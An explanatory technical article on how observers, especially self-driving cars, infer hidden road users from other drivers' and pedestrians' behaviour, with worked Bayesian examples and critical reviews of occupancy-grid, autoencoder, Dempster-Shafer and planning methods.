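# Inferring hidden environment state from other agents' behavior

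## How an action can reveal something the observer cannot see

People, and increasingly machines, learn about places they cannot see by watching others who can. For example, suppose a car in the right lane of a road with two lanes in each direction brakes before a crosswalk, hiding part of the crosswalk from a driver coming up in the left lane. The second driver sees no pedestrian, but the first driver could see the curb and probably braked for a reason, so the braking is evidence that somebody is there.

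Road engineers call this arrangement the multiple-threat scenario, because a pedestrian who passes safely in front of the stopped car can then step into the path of the other one. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describe an idealized version of the encounter, in which the second driver notices the braking, assumes that the first is yielding to a pedestrian, and slows before the pedestrian comes into view. This version also includes a yield line some way before the crosswalk, which gives the second driver a direct view past the stopped car, so the pedestrian's safety does not depend on the inference alone.

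In *People as Sensors* (2017), Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues turned the same scene into a method for self-driving cars, and the idea is still in use. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes research that predicts what hidden regions contain from how visible road users interact. *Don't double it* (2026) presents a model that uses the paths of visible road users to predict, among other things, the likely occupancy of hidden places. Cognitive scientists study how people make the same inference, and economists study it in people who observe one another's choices.

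The *observer* is the person or machine that watches and draws the inference, in this case the driver in the left lane. The *hidden state* is the fact about the environment that the observer cannot perceive directly, such as whether a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. *Occlusion* means that something blocks the observer's view. The braking driver has a *private observation*, something they have perceived and the observer has not.

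Braking for a pedestrian is an *information-driven action*, because it is explained by something the driver has perceived rather than by a liking for braking. The term also covers actions taken to find something out. In an example from *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to the Korean one. The detour makes sense if he hoped to find a third truck, the Mexican one, but a liking for walking would not explain it. The cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio called such acts epistemic actions. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* gives their main example, Tetris players who turn a falling block on the screen to see where it fits instead of turning it in their heads. Observers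 can infer quite specifically what someone is trying to learn. Croom and Firestone (2023) showed people videos of others shaking a box to learn either how many objects were in it or what shape they were, and viewers could tell which, even when the contents were the same.

### Bayes' rule applied to an action

Write s for the hidden state and a for the action. Bayes' rule says how belief about s should change once the observer has seen a:

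P(s | a) ∝ P(a | s) P(s)

P(s) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the action. P(a | s) is the likelihood, the probability that the agent would act this way if the state were s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every possible state and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a pedestrian is on the hidden part of the crosswalk one time in ten, and the driver ahead brakes with probability 0.8 if a pedestrian is there and 0.1 if the way is clear. The driver then brakes with a pedestrian present in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all approaches, and with the way clear in 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of a pedestrian, given that the car brakes, is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Braking is eight times as likely when a pedestrian is there, but the crosswalk is still slightly more likely to be clear, because it is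 clear nine times in ten.

Holding speed is evidence too, because it makes a pedestrian less likely. Of all approaches, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 involve a pedestrian and held speed, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 involve held speed and no pedestrian. Seeing the speed held therefore lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 0.1 to 0.02 / 0.83, or about 0.024.

If the driver has only an even chance of being able to see the spot, and otherwise brakes with probability 0.1 whatever is there, the likelihood of braking when a pedestrian is present drops to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Braking then raises the probability of a pedestrian to only 0.045 / 0.135, or 0.33. Holding speed is also weaker evidence that the spot is empty, and leaves the probability of a pedestrian at 0.064.

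The figure of 0.8 is made up, and real drivers vary widely. *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (Li, Klavins and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 3,300 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 Minnesota intersections without traffic lights. The share of drivers who yielded ranged from 70.36 percent at the busiest site, which had 840 encounters, to zero at two others. One of those two had only 20 encounters, so its true rate could well be one in ten. Replacing 0.8 with 0.70 makes little difference when a car brakes, since the probability of a pedestrian still rises to 0.44. The assumption matters more where drivers brake for a pedestrian no more often than they brake for an empty road. There, a car that holds its speed should leave the probability at 0.1, but an observer who still assumes 0.8 will lower it to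 0.024.

### What makes an action informative

An action can reveal a hidden state only if P(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, differs between states. For this to happen, the agent must be able to perceive the state, care about it, and be in a situation where a different state would have led to a different action.

In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank use a search for good coffee in Paris to illustrate why the actor needs information about the hidden state. An onlooker learns almost nothing about a café's coffee from seeing a tourist walk in, since the tourist probably picked it at random. Seeing a local woman walk into another café is better evidence, because she could know where the coffee is good. The actor's information can also be indirect, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian because a crossing guard has raised a hand.

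People's actions reveal what they know only if they care enough to act on it. The local may have been short of time and taken the nearest cup. The National Academies list the case of a driver who sees the pedestrian but keeps going. Actions also reveal nothing about things the person has no interest in. Shafto and his co-authors imagine Tim, who loves squeaking and pulls the one knob on his toy that squeaks. An onlooker learns that the knob works, but not whether the toy can do other things.

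An action can be uninformative even when the agent perceives the hidden object and cares about it. A bus driver pulling in at a stop just before the crosswalk may see the pedestrian and would certainly stop for one, but was going to stop anyway, so the probability of a pedestrian stays at 0.1. Precaution also makes an action less informative, though the effect is milder. *Don't double it* gives the example of a cyclist who has seen nothing but slows beside a row of parked cars in case a door opens. If the driver in the crosswalk example took similar care at blind spots, and so braked on a clear road with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, braking would raise the probability of a pedestrian only to 0.18.

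An observer can also infer more by considering what the agent could have done instead. Shafto and colleagues describe a box with two buttons and a light. Bob, who knows how the box works, presses both buttons and the light comes on. The physical event alone fits three hypotheses equally well: the left button turns on the light, the right button does, or both are needed. But if one button were enough, Bob could have pressed that one alone. If he chooses with equal probability among the presses that would work, he presses both with probability 1 when both are needed and 1/2 when only one is. The probability that both are needed therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

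*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal counterpart to these conditions, using causal diagrams to represent decision problems. A decision rule *responds* to a variable if changing that variable, while holding everything outside the model fixed, would change the decision in at least one case. For every optimal rule to respond, there must be a causal path from the variable to the decision and a reason to use the information that arrives along it. The paper's example is a program that predicts students' grades. The program may receive the student's gender, but gender has no bearing on grades in the example, so an optimal program can ignore it. The program never receives the student's race but still responds to it, because race affects which high school the student attended and the program uses the school. The definition covers only whether a decision rule responds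 to a variable, so working out how much an action reveals still requires the likelihoods.

People seem to apply something like these conditions without instruction. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, point out that following a friend to a restaurant is useful only if the friend both knows a good one and is hungry. They tested the idea in a treasure hunt with 222 participants, 16 of whom they later excluded. Participants needed an amulet to reach a treasure but did not know which of several wizards had it, while a computer-controlled player did. At each turn, a participant could move, or pay a smaller cost to watch the other player take one step. On a map where the other player's route would reveal the amulet's location, people watched for about six steps. When the route showed that the player was heading for a different treasure and would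 reveal nothing useful, they stopped after about four. A model that weighed the likely value of watching against its cost correlated with people's behavior at 0.83 across the game's levels, about as high as the correlation between two halves of the participants.

### The agent's wants inside the likelihood

The number 0.8 depends partly on what the driver wants. Shafto and colleagues call this term of Bayes' rule "fundamentally psychological", and Baker and colleagues divide it into what the agent would perceive in a given situation, what the agent would come to believe, and what someone with those beliefs and certain desires would do.

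A *reward function* states those desires as numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better; a cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. To get from costs to probabilities, researchers usually assume a *noisily rational* agent, which mostly takes the better action but sometimes a worse one. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to minus its cost. If braking costs our driver 2.2 units of delay, driving on toward a pedestrian costs 3.6, and driving on over an empty crosswalk costs nothing, the formula gives the braking probabilities used above, 0.8 with a pedestrian and 0.1 without. If the driver's concern for pedestrians is halved, from 3.6 to 1.8, the probability of braking for one falls to 0.4. Seeing the driver brake then raises the observer's belief only to 0.31. This is close to the 0.33 for the driver who could see the spot only half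 the time, so the observer could hardly tell the two drivers apart from one press of the brake.

The same action can sometimes support opposite inferences, depending on what the agent wants. In *Taking account of others' goals in social information use*, Blakey, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) had 190 children aged three to seven watch a puppet pick a carrot-shaped capsule, peek inside, and keep it or hand it back. Some capsules held orange felt and others a knitted worm. The children knew that Rabbit wanted felt and Bird wanted worms, so a capsule that Rabbit kept had felt in it and one that Bird kept had a worm. From about age four, children could keep track of a puppet's goal that conflicted with their own. They could work out what the puppet had found only from about six, so using someone's goal to infer what is hidden is evidently a separate ability from knowing the goal.

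### Two inferences from one formula

An action depends on both the state of the world and what the agent wants, so an observer who is sure of one can infer the other. The driver at the crosswalk assumes that other drivers do not want to hit people, so when a car brakes, the driver infers that someone is probably crossing. A passenger who saw the same car brake but could see that the crosswalk was empty would infer something about the car's driver instead, perhaps that he is nervous.

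Estimating an agent's reward function from its behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In the classical version, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes it, the learner knows how the environment works and sees its full state. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that assigns zero to everything, since an agent with no preferences might do anything. Inferring hidden parts of the environment from behavior is also ambiguous, since a driver might brake just as hard for a dog as for a pedestrian.

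*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of the world. The paper's method instead infers the model of the world from the agent's behavior and goal. The agent is given many either-or goals, and each choice shows which alternative it can more reliably achieve. From enough choices, an algorithm estimates the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The guaranteed error bound shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences of subgoals. For an event with a true probability of one half and an agent that always performs optimally, sequences of 51 subgoals bring the error within 0.1. There is no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, however well it performs. The method estimates how the world works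 in general, not what is behind a particular truck. It also requires the freedom to set the agent's goals, which an observer on the road lacks when watching a few seconds of somebody else's driving.

Some methods use both inferences, one after the other. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) first learn drivers' cost functions from recorded driving, assuming that those drivers perceived everything correctly. The method then holds the cost functions fixed to infer what is hidden.

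In most of the driving, robot and search studies that follow, the observer takes what the agent wants as given and infers the hidden state of the world from the agent's actions. What the agent wants is either written down explicitly or implicit in a learned model of typical behavior. In the later cases, the observer has to infer both the hidden state and what the agent wants from the same actions.

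## A braking driver as a sensor for a hidden pedestrian

The driver in the crosswalk example only had to judge whether anybody was there. A self-driving car plans its path through a map, so it also needs to know where the person might be. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat another driver's braking as a measurement, much like a laser scanner reading, and use it to update the map in places the scanner cannot reach. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) credit Afolabi and colleagues with coining the method's name, *people as sensors*.

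The original experiment uses the multiple-threat scene. A second car, with a human driver, hides a pedestrian from the *ego vehicle*, which is driving researchers' term for the vehicle that observes and plans.

### From an action to a map

An *occupancy grid* is a map of cells, each with a probability of being occupied. When a laser beam bounces off something, the software raises the probability for the cell where the beam stopped and lowers it for the cells the beam crossed. No beam reaches the cells behind the second car, so they usually stay at 0.5, meaning it is unknown whether they are occupied.

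To fill in those cells, Afolabi and colleagues needed a *driver sensor model*, a learned relation between what lies ahead of a driver and what the driver does. They cut driving recordings into half-second snippets and grouped these into ten typical actions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For each cell ahead of the driver, they counted how often each action occurred when the cell was occupied and when it was free. The counts give a table of P(a | m), the probability of action a when the cell is in state m. This is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, estimated from data rather than guessed like the 0.8 used earlier. Some later methods instead derive the likelihood from a driver's objective function.

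The last step combines the table with the ordinary map, one cell at a time. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is free:

new odds = odds in the ordinary map × P(a | occupied) / P(a | free)

Suppose drivers brake hard in 30 percent of snippets when a certain cell is occupied and in 5 percent when it is free (these numbers are invented). Hard braking then multiplies the odds of occupancy by six. For a hidden cell with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, the odds rise from 1 to 6, which is a probability of 0.86. If a brief scanner view of the cell had put the probability at 0.2, hard braking would raise it to 0.6. An action three times as common when the cell is free would lower the hidden cell's probability from 0.5 to 0.25.

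The starting probability matters here as much as it did in the crosswalk example. A given square meter of road has a pedestrian on it far less than half the time. If the true figure were 2 percent, the same hard braking would raise it only to 11 percent. A grid that starts every hidden cell at 0.5 will therefore tend to overestimate the probability of a pedestrian, unless something else corrects for it.

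Afolabi and colleagues make four simplifying assumptions, and each can fail on a real road.

The map's cells are independent, so it cannot represent a single pedestrian who must be in one of them. Suppose a pedestrian is present with probability 0.47, as in the earlier example, and is equally likely to be in any of ten cells. Each cell then has a probability of 0.047. Treating the cells as independent gives a probability of 0.38 that at least one is occupied, which is below the correct 0.47, and a probability of 0.08 that two or more are occupied, which is impossible with at most one pedestrian.

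The method also uses only one driver, and it assumes that this driver's actions do not depend on the ego vehicle. A driver who slows to let the ego vehicle change lanes would look like one who slows for a pedestrian. The method also assumes that the driver's action at each moment depends only on the scene at that moment. Real drivers take time to react, and may still be slowing for a pedestrian who has already reached the other side.

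### The simulator test

Five people drove the second car in a simulator, producing 1,440 interactions and 281,506 maps. Half the trials had no pedestrian, and the ego vehicle kept a constant speed throughout.

Afolabi and colleagues scored the maps with a measure called *image similarity*, which, despite its name, is lower for better maps. They first marked each cell as occupied if its probability of being occupied was at least 0.6, and as free otherwise. For each occupied cell in the estimated map, they found the distance to the nearest occupied cell in the true map, counted in steps along rows and columns, and then averaged these distances. They did the same from the true map to the estimated one, repeated both steps for free cells, and added the four averages. Unlike a count of wrong cells, this score penalizes a pedestrian placed one cell off less than one placed on the wrong side of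 the road.

Two identical maps score zero. On a ten-by-ten grid with one pedestrian, a map that places the pedestrian two cells too far left scores 2 + 2 for the occupied cells. The free cells add about 0.02, because 98 of the 99 match exactly.

| Point in the trial | Ordinary grid | Grid with the driver's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.863 | 0.218 |
| Middle | 1.071 | 0.068 |
| End | 0.377 | 0.289 |
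| Average | 1.085 | 0.169 |

The driver's actions help most at the start, when the ego vehicle can see least. The ordinary grid's score is then more than eight times that of the grid that uses the driver's actions. By the end it is only about 30 percent higher, probably because the ego vehicle has moved far enough forward to see most of the crosswalk. The grid that uses the driver's actions also gets worse between the middle and the end. When Afolabi and colleagues looked at the drivers individually, most followed the overall pattern, but results near the end were significantly better for two of the five. With so few drivers, it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

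The early advantage matters because a warning is most useful while there is still time to brake. But the test favored the method, because each trial had only one possible hidden pedestrian and one crosswalk, so the drivers had few other reasons to slow down. On a street, they might also slow for a parking space or a queue of traffic.

### The test on street videos

For a more realistic test, Afolabi and colleagues used a public collection of dashboard videos described in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016). Kotseruba and colleagues picked 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from about 240 hours of driving. Most of the clips are from Kremenchuk, Ukraine. They labeled what the driver was doing and drew boxes around the pedestrians who mattered to that driver.

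Afolabi and colleagues used video from a camera inside the car whose driver they labeled, so the pedestrians were visible. There was no second vehicle with a blocked view, so the researchers had to imagine one. They treated the camera car as the obstruction and kept only the moments when it might have hidden the pedestrian from someone else. One advantage is that the video shows where the pedestrian really was. But the clips don't include speeds or exact positions, so the researchers had to estimate each pedestrian's position from the bounding box in the image.

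The data were too rough for an occupancy grid, so they used a landmark map, which stores an object's estimated position instead of a probability for every cell. They took 76,514 samples from the clips and used a fifth of them to fit a logistic regression relating the driver's action to the pedestrian's relative position. Before using the driver's action, the method treats all hidden positions as equally likely, which gives the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064. The table shows how that probability changes when the method uses the action.

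| Driver's action | Probability at the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

Observing a stopped car, the most dangerous case of the multiple-threat scenario, quadruples the probability assigned to the pedestrian's true position. Observing a slowing car would give an earlier warning but raises that probability by only a quarter. This may be because a driver can start slowing when the pedestrian is anywhere from the curb to halfway across, whereas a car is usually stopped when the pedestrian is close in front of it.

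Afolabi and colleagues write that the method gives useful predictions for a majority of the actions. Predictions for three of the five actions improve on the starting value, but the improvement for speeding up is just 5 percent. The number of samples also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the samples come from at most 346 clips, or about 221 samples per clip, and successive frames of one clip show nearly the same scene.

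Afolabi and colleagues offer two explanations for why the two actions made the estimate worse. One is that steady driving gives little information about what is hidden. The other is that few of the samples they kept show a car moving at a steady speed, so the model had little to learn from. They expect better results from data with exact positions and a more even mix of actions.

The first explanation does not fit the numbers well. If steady driving carried no information, the probability should have stayed near 0.064, but for a fast-moving car it fell by a factor of about thirty. Fast driving therefore strongly shifted the model's estimate of the pedestrian's location elsewhere. A shortage of samples could explain that, and so could the way the videos were labeled. Kotseruba and colleagues drew boxes only around people who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention, so someone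 walking along the sidewalk with no plan to cross, whom a driver could pass at speed, might not have had a box.

### Credit for an empty road

The figure of 0.002 also calls for caution because of how the street-video test is scored. A good method should lower the probability of a pedestrian when a car holds its speed, as in the crosswalk example. But the test includes only moments with a pedestrian, and only the place where that pedestrian was, so it always counts lowering the probability as a mistake and leaves out the many moments when the road was empty.

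This can reverse the result, as it does in the earlier crosswalk example. The driver holds speed in 830 of 1,000 approaches, and a pedestrian is present in 20 of those 830. Seeing the driver hold speed should therefore lower the observer's probability of a pedestrian from 0.1 to 0.024. One common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none) and add up the squares, so lower totals are better. Over all 830 approaches, lowering the probability improves the total from 24.3 to 19.5. Over the 20 with a pedestrian, it worsens the total from 16.2 to 19.0. A researcher who scored only those 20 would conclude that the observer should have ignored the driver.

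The landmark map could not have shown that the road was empty, because it spreads the probability over possible positions of a pedestrian and has no entry for "nobody". When the car moves fast, the method can only shift probability to other positions in the hidden area.

An occupancy grid can represent an empty road, and the simulator study included many trials without a pedestrian, but the image-similarity score could not reward the method for inferring that the road was clear. The score counts every cell below 0.6 as free. If the hidden cells of the ordinary grid stayed at the usual 0.5, they already counted as free, so lowering them to 0.02 because the other driver kept going would not have changed the score. In these trials, the score could only penalize the method for inferring a pedestrian who was not there. A self-driving car needs to know when the road is clear to avoid creeping past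 every parked van.

Itkina and colleagues provide a better check by retesting the original clustering method on one-second stretches of driving at a real intersection without traffic lights. The recordings show the intersection from above, so the true state of every cell is known, and the researchers scored occupied and free cells separately. Answering 0.5 for every cell gives a mean squared error of 0.25 on both kinds. For the area ahead of a single driver, the original method had an error of 0.188 on occupied cells and 0.206 on free ones. So a driver's behavior helps identify free road, but only a little, and slightly less than it helps identify occupied road.

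Occupied and free cells need separate scores because few cells are occupied. In the same test, the method classified 51.2 percent of occupied cells and 46.3 percent of free cells correctly, with occupancy probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 counted as unknown. Its overall accuracy was 46.5 percent, so close to the figure for free cells that only a few percent of the cells can have been occupied. An observer who called every cell free would be over 90 percent accurate overall but would miss every road user. Classification is difficult partly because one action can fit several hidden scenes. A driver at a steady speed, for example, may be on an open road or in moving traffic.

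More recent work has dealt with both problems. The model in *Don't double it* can label a hidden position as a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "no class", so an empty position is one of its possible answers. The paper scores the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct detections, correct empties, false alarms and misses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

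TP and TN are the numbers of positions correctly labeled occupied and empty, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0. Depending on how much of the scene was hidden, the best version of the paper's model scored between 0.20 and 0.31 when positions had to match exactly, and between 0.31 and 0.45 with a tolerance of two meters. These modest scores do not come entirely from other drivers' behavior, because the model can also estimate a hidden car's position from where it was visible a moment earlier.

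### Pedestrians as sensors for approaching cars

An observer can also infer a hidden car from a visible pedestrian. Someone standing at a corner can often see down a side street that a driver cannot, and has good reason to watch for cars. Kotseruba and colleagues describe a woman looking at her phone as she walks toward the road. Near the curb she looks up and slows because a car is still moving toward her, and when the car slows, she speeds up and crosses. An observer who could see only the woman would have some evidence from her slowing that a car was coming, and from her speeding up that it was giving way.

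In *Recognizing people in blind spots based on surrounding behavior*, Hara, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) first covered parts of volleyball video frames and trained a neural network to predict whether the covered part contained a person. It was right 90.3 percent of the time. This figure includes correct predictions that nobody was there, which the score on the street videos leaves out. Volleyball is an easier case than traffic because each team has six players on court in a fairly regular formation. A network could do well partly by detecting that a player is missing, without learning anything from how the others react.

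In 2020 Hara and several of the same colleagues applied the idea to road traffic. As Itkina and colleagues describe it, the method infers from pedestrians' reactions that a car is approaching outside the field of view. *Predicting Appearance of Vehicles From Blind Spots Based on Pedestrian Behaviors* (2022) continued the group's work at crossroads. A pedestrian's reaction is probably harder to interpret than a driver's braking, because people on foot also stop at the curb to check a phone or wait for a friend, and a careful person pauses and looks both ways whether or not a car is coming.

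## Several drivers at an intersection, and models of whole traffic scenes

A driver's movements can be ambiguous. Someone driving at a steady speed may have an open road ahead or may be keeping pace with a line of cars. Itkina and colleagues designed their method to account for this ambiguity, and extended it to scenes where several visible drivers react to the same hidden area.

The ambiguity is a problem for any method that gives each cell a single probability. If the lane is open in half the cases of steady driving and has traffic in the other half, its cells get probabilities near 0.5, which is also the value for "unknown". The blended map no longer shows that the cells are correlated, with the lane holding either a line of cars or nothing. Two maps, each with a probability of one half, would keep that information.

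### One second of driving and 100 possible maps

To get separate maps, Itkina and colleagues used a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to give several possible answers to the same input, with a probability for each. The input is a driver's position, heading, velocity and acceleration, sampled ten times over one second. The network's encoder turns this into a probability for each of 100 *latent classes*. The network forms these classes itself during training, without labels such as "following traffic" or "braking for a pedestrian".

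The decoder turns each class into an occupancy grid of an area 20 by 30 meters ahead of the driver, with cells one meter square. Because the decoder receives only the class, the method has a fixed set of 100 maps, and the driver's movement determines how probable each one is.

During training, a second encoder receives the true map as well as the movement. It learns to choose classes that suit the true map, while the decoder learns to reproduce the map from the class. A penalty pulls the first encoder's probabilities toward the second's, so that the first learns to predict the right class from movement alone. Another term rewards classes that carry information about the map, which discourages the network from putting every driver into the same class. Mistakes on occupied cells count for more because few cells are occupied. On the road, the method uses only the first encoder and the decoder.

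The older clustering method groups drivers by how similarly they move and only then counts what was ahead of the drivers in each group. The newer method forms classes based on what each class predicts about the road. For a driver who slows down, the two most probable maps both show something ahead. For one driver at a steady speed, the two most probable maps showed an open lane and a lane with traffic, and their probabilities were almost equal.

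For another steady driver, traffic was the more probable of the two. Itkina and colleagues suggest this is because the recordings contained more traffic at that spot. The input includes the driver's position, so the network can learn where cars usually are, which is useful but doesn't involve reading the driver's reactions. The training and test vehicles also came from the same intersection, so the results do not show how well the method would work at a new one.

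### Two drivers and one hidden cell

In one recorded scene, the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left behind a car that hides the oncoming traffic. Four visible drivers are stopped because a hidden car is passing. The map inferred from each driver's behavior suggests that something is in the hidden area, and the ego vehicle has to combine the four maps into one.

Itkina and colleagues did this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which divides belief about a cell among "occupied", "free" and "undecided". If a driver's map gives a cell probability p of being occupied, the method assigns 0.95 × p to "occupied", 0.95 × (1 − p) to "free", and the remaining 0.05 to "undecided". For p = 0.8, the three parts are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The method converts these back to an ordinary probability by splitting the undecided part equally between "occupied" and "free", so the probability that the cell is occupied is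 0.76 + 0.025 = 0.785.

Now suppose a second driver's map also gives the cell 0.8. The method multiplies each part of the first driver's belief by each part of the second's. It discards the products that pair "occupied" with "free", because they contradict each other, and is left with:

- occupied: 0.76 × 0.76 + 2 × 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.654
- free: 0.19 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.055
- undecided: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

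These add up to 0.711. Dividing each by that total gives 0.919, 0.077 and 0.004, so the probability that the cell is occupied is now about 0.92. With four such drivers, that probability is above 0.99.

The theory usefully distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence. If one driver's map gives a cell a probability of 0.8 and another's gives it 0.2, less than 1 percent of the belief is undecided. If no driver's map covers a cell, all of the belief is undecided. But the final conversion gives both cells a probability of 0.5, so a planner that receives only the finished map cannot tell them apart.

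A bigger difficulty is that the calculation treats the drivers as independent. Suppose the second driver cannot see the hidden lane and stopped only because the car in front did. In the notation used earlier, with a₁ and a₂ for the two drivers' actions:

P(a₁, a₂ | s) = P(a₁ | s) × P(a₂ | a₁, s)

The second driver would have stopped behind the first regardless of what was in the lane. The last factor is therefore the same whether the lane is occupied or free, so it cancels. The probability that the cell is occupied should stay at 0.785, but the fusion formula raises it to 0.92 without any new evidence. Economists have studied a similar mistake in people who treat copied choices as independent ones.

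The four-driver scene contains such a queue. One driver has stopped behind two of the others, and the map inferred for this driver shows occupied space where those two cars are standing. The ego vehicle can already see them, and they may be the whole reason for the stop. The network cannot account for this possibility because it receives each driver's movement separately. Wherever the driver's grid also reaches the hidden lane, the formula counts the stop as further evidence about the lane.

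Averaging the drivers' maps would avoid the double-counting, since the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8, but it would also waste the evidence from a second driver who did have a separate view. When Itkina and colleagues tried averaging, it did about as well as the Dempster-Shafer calculation. They think this may be because many of the hidden cells lie to the side of the visible drivers, away from whatever those drivers are reacting to. We would also expect this result if the drivers' agreement was often not independent, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

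### Better overall, worse on occupied cells

The test covered 578 ego vehicles and used the same intersection recordings as the single-driver test, from the public INTERACTION dataset. The scores include only cells hidden from the ego vehicle. They also exclude cells that the older clustering method marked as unknown, which helps explain why that method's accuracy is so much higher here than in the single-driver test.

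| Method | Accuracy, occupied cells | Accuracy, free cells | Accuracy, all cells | Squared error, occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older clustering method, Dempster-Shafer | 0.834 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.146 |
| Autoencoder, Dempster-Shafer | 0.660 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.303 |
| Autoencoder, averaging | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.269 |

The autoencoder is more accurate overall, but it misses 34 percent of the occupied cells, twice as many as the older method. Its squared error on occupied cells is also worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 for every cell, so when it misses an occupied cell, it is often fairly confident that the cell is free.

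The overall figure doesn't show this because only 1 or 2 percent of the cells can have been occupied. If 150 of 10,000 hidden cells were occupied, the older method would miss about 25 of them and the autoencoder about 51. Of the 9,850 free cells, the older method would fail to recognize about 3,150 and the autoencoder about 2,740. The autoencoder therefore avoids roughly 16 errors on free cells for each additional occupied cell it misses. That is not obviously an improvement, because an error on a free cell may make the car slow down unnecessarily, while a missed occupied cell may put it in the path of a cyclist.

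Itkina and colleagues point out that the older method tends to predict "occupied" in these regions, which helps it on occupied cells and hurts it on free ones. The autoencoder also did slightly better on image similarity, the score that gives partial credit for near misses. When the researchers scored the best of its three most probable maps, accuracy on occupied cells rose to 0.746. But picking the best of three requires knowing the true map, so a car on the road would have to allow for all three.

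### From a map to a plan

An occupancy grid does not show where a hidden car is going, since a parked car and one moving at 50 kilometers per hour can fill the same cells. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (Christianos, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second network. It uses the combined map and the road layout to generate up to 1,000 possible paths for road users coming out of hidden areas.

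The planner then compares possible paths for the ego vehicle. Each has a penalty that rises with sharp acceleration, straying from the lane, ending far from the goal, and coming close to other road users. Coming close to a path generated for a hidden road user also adds to the penalty, in proportion to the probability that the road user exists.

Christianos and colleagues tested the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. For comparison, they also ran it with full knowledge of the hidden road users and with no allowance for them. The latter two versions chose identical paths in 98 percent of scenes. Most hidden road users are too far away to matter or come into view long before the ego vehicle has to react. The researchers called a scene critical if knowing about the hidden road users changed the cost of the best path at some point. The table shows how much each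 planner's cost exceeded the fully informed planner's.

| Planner | All scenes | Critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 0.31% | 8.03% |
| Uses drivers' behavior, but no learned paths | 15.64% | 10.20% |
| Uses learned paths, but not drivers' behavior | 17.17% | 8.43% |
| Uses both | 8.92% | 5.97% |

Accounting for hidden road users raises the planner's cost in ordinary driving, because the ego vehicle keeps making room for people who are not there. In the critical scenes it lowers the cost, but only for the planner that uses both drivers' behavior and learned paths. Without the drivers' behavior, the planner does slightly worse than one that ignores hidden road users. This is some of the more direct evidence that other drivers' reactions can improve a plan, but the differences are only a few percent, and Christianos and colleagues give no error bars. The cost rises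 smoothly as road users get closer, with no separate penalty for a crash, so it does not show how many collisions the method would prevent.

They also reconstructed a scene in which a cyclist crosses behind a stopped truck. The planner drove at 3.65 meters per second instead of 4 and stayed 1.6 meters farther from the hidden area. The only clue to the cyclist was a visible vehicle braking, and the researchers concede that this might not be enough evidence. The planner may have been responding mainly to the hidden area itself.

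### One car, many predictions

Both methods interpret each driver separately, within a box of fixed size, and combine the results afterward. Scene Informer, a 2024 model by Lange, Li and Kochenderfer, processes the paths of all visible road users and the road layout together. According to *Don't double it*, the model places *anchor points*, possible positions for a road user, every 1.5 meters across the hidden areas and at the latest position of each road user it has observed. For each anchor point in a hidden area, it estimates the probability that a road user is there and several paths they might take.

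Because Scene Informer processes the road users together, it could learn that later drivers in a queue add little information to what the first driver reveals, which the Dempster-Shafer formula cannot learn. *Don't double it* does not test whether Scene Informer has learned this.

Scene Informer has a different kind of duplication, which gives *Don't double it* its title. Empty anchor points vastly outnumber occupied ones, so a model could do well in training by calling everything empty. To prevent this, training gives occupied points a weight of 50. It also requires the position to match exactly, so a model that places a hidden car at the neighboring point is penalized once for missing the car and again for a false alarm. The model risks a smaller penalty by marking the whole neighborhood as occupied, because training penalizes a false alarm much less than a miss. It therefore predicts a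 cluster of cars around one real car, each with its own set of paths for the planner to avoid.

*Don't double it* presents a successor called MatchInformer, which pairs each real road user with exactly one anchor point before calculating the penalties. The cost of a pairing is:

cost = λ_pos × distance − λ_class × probability of the correct class

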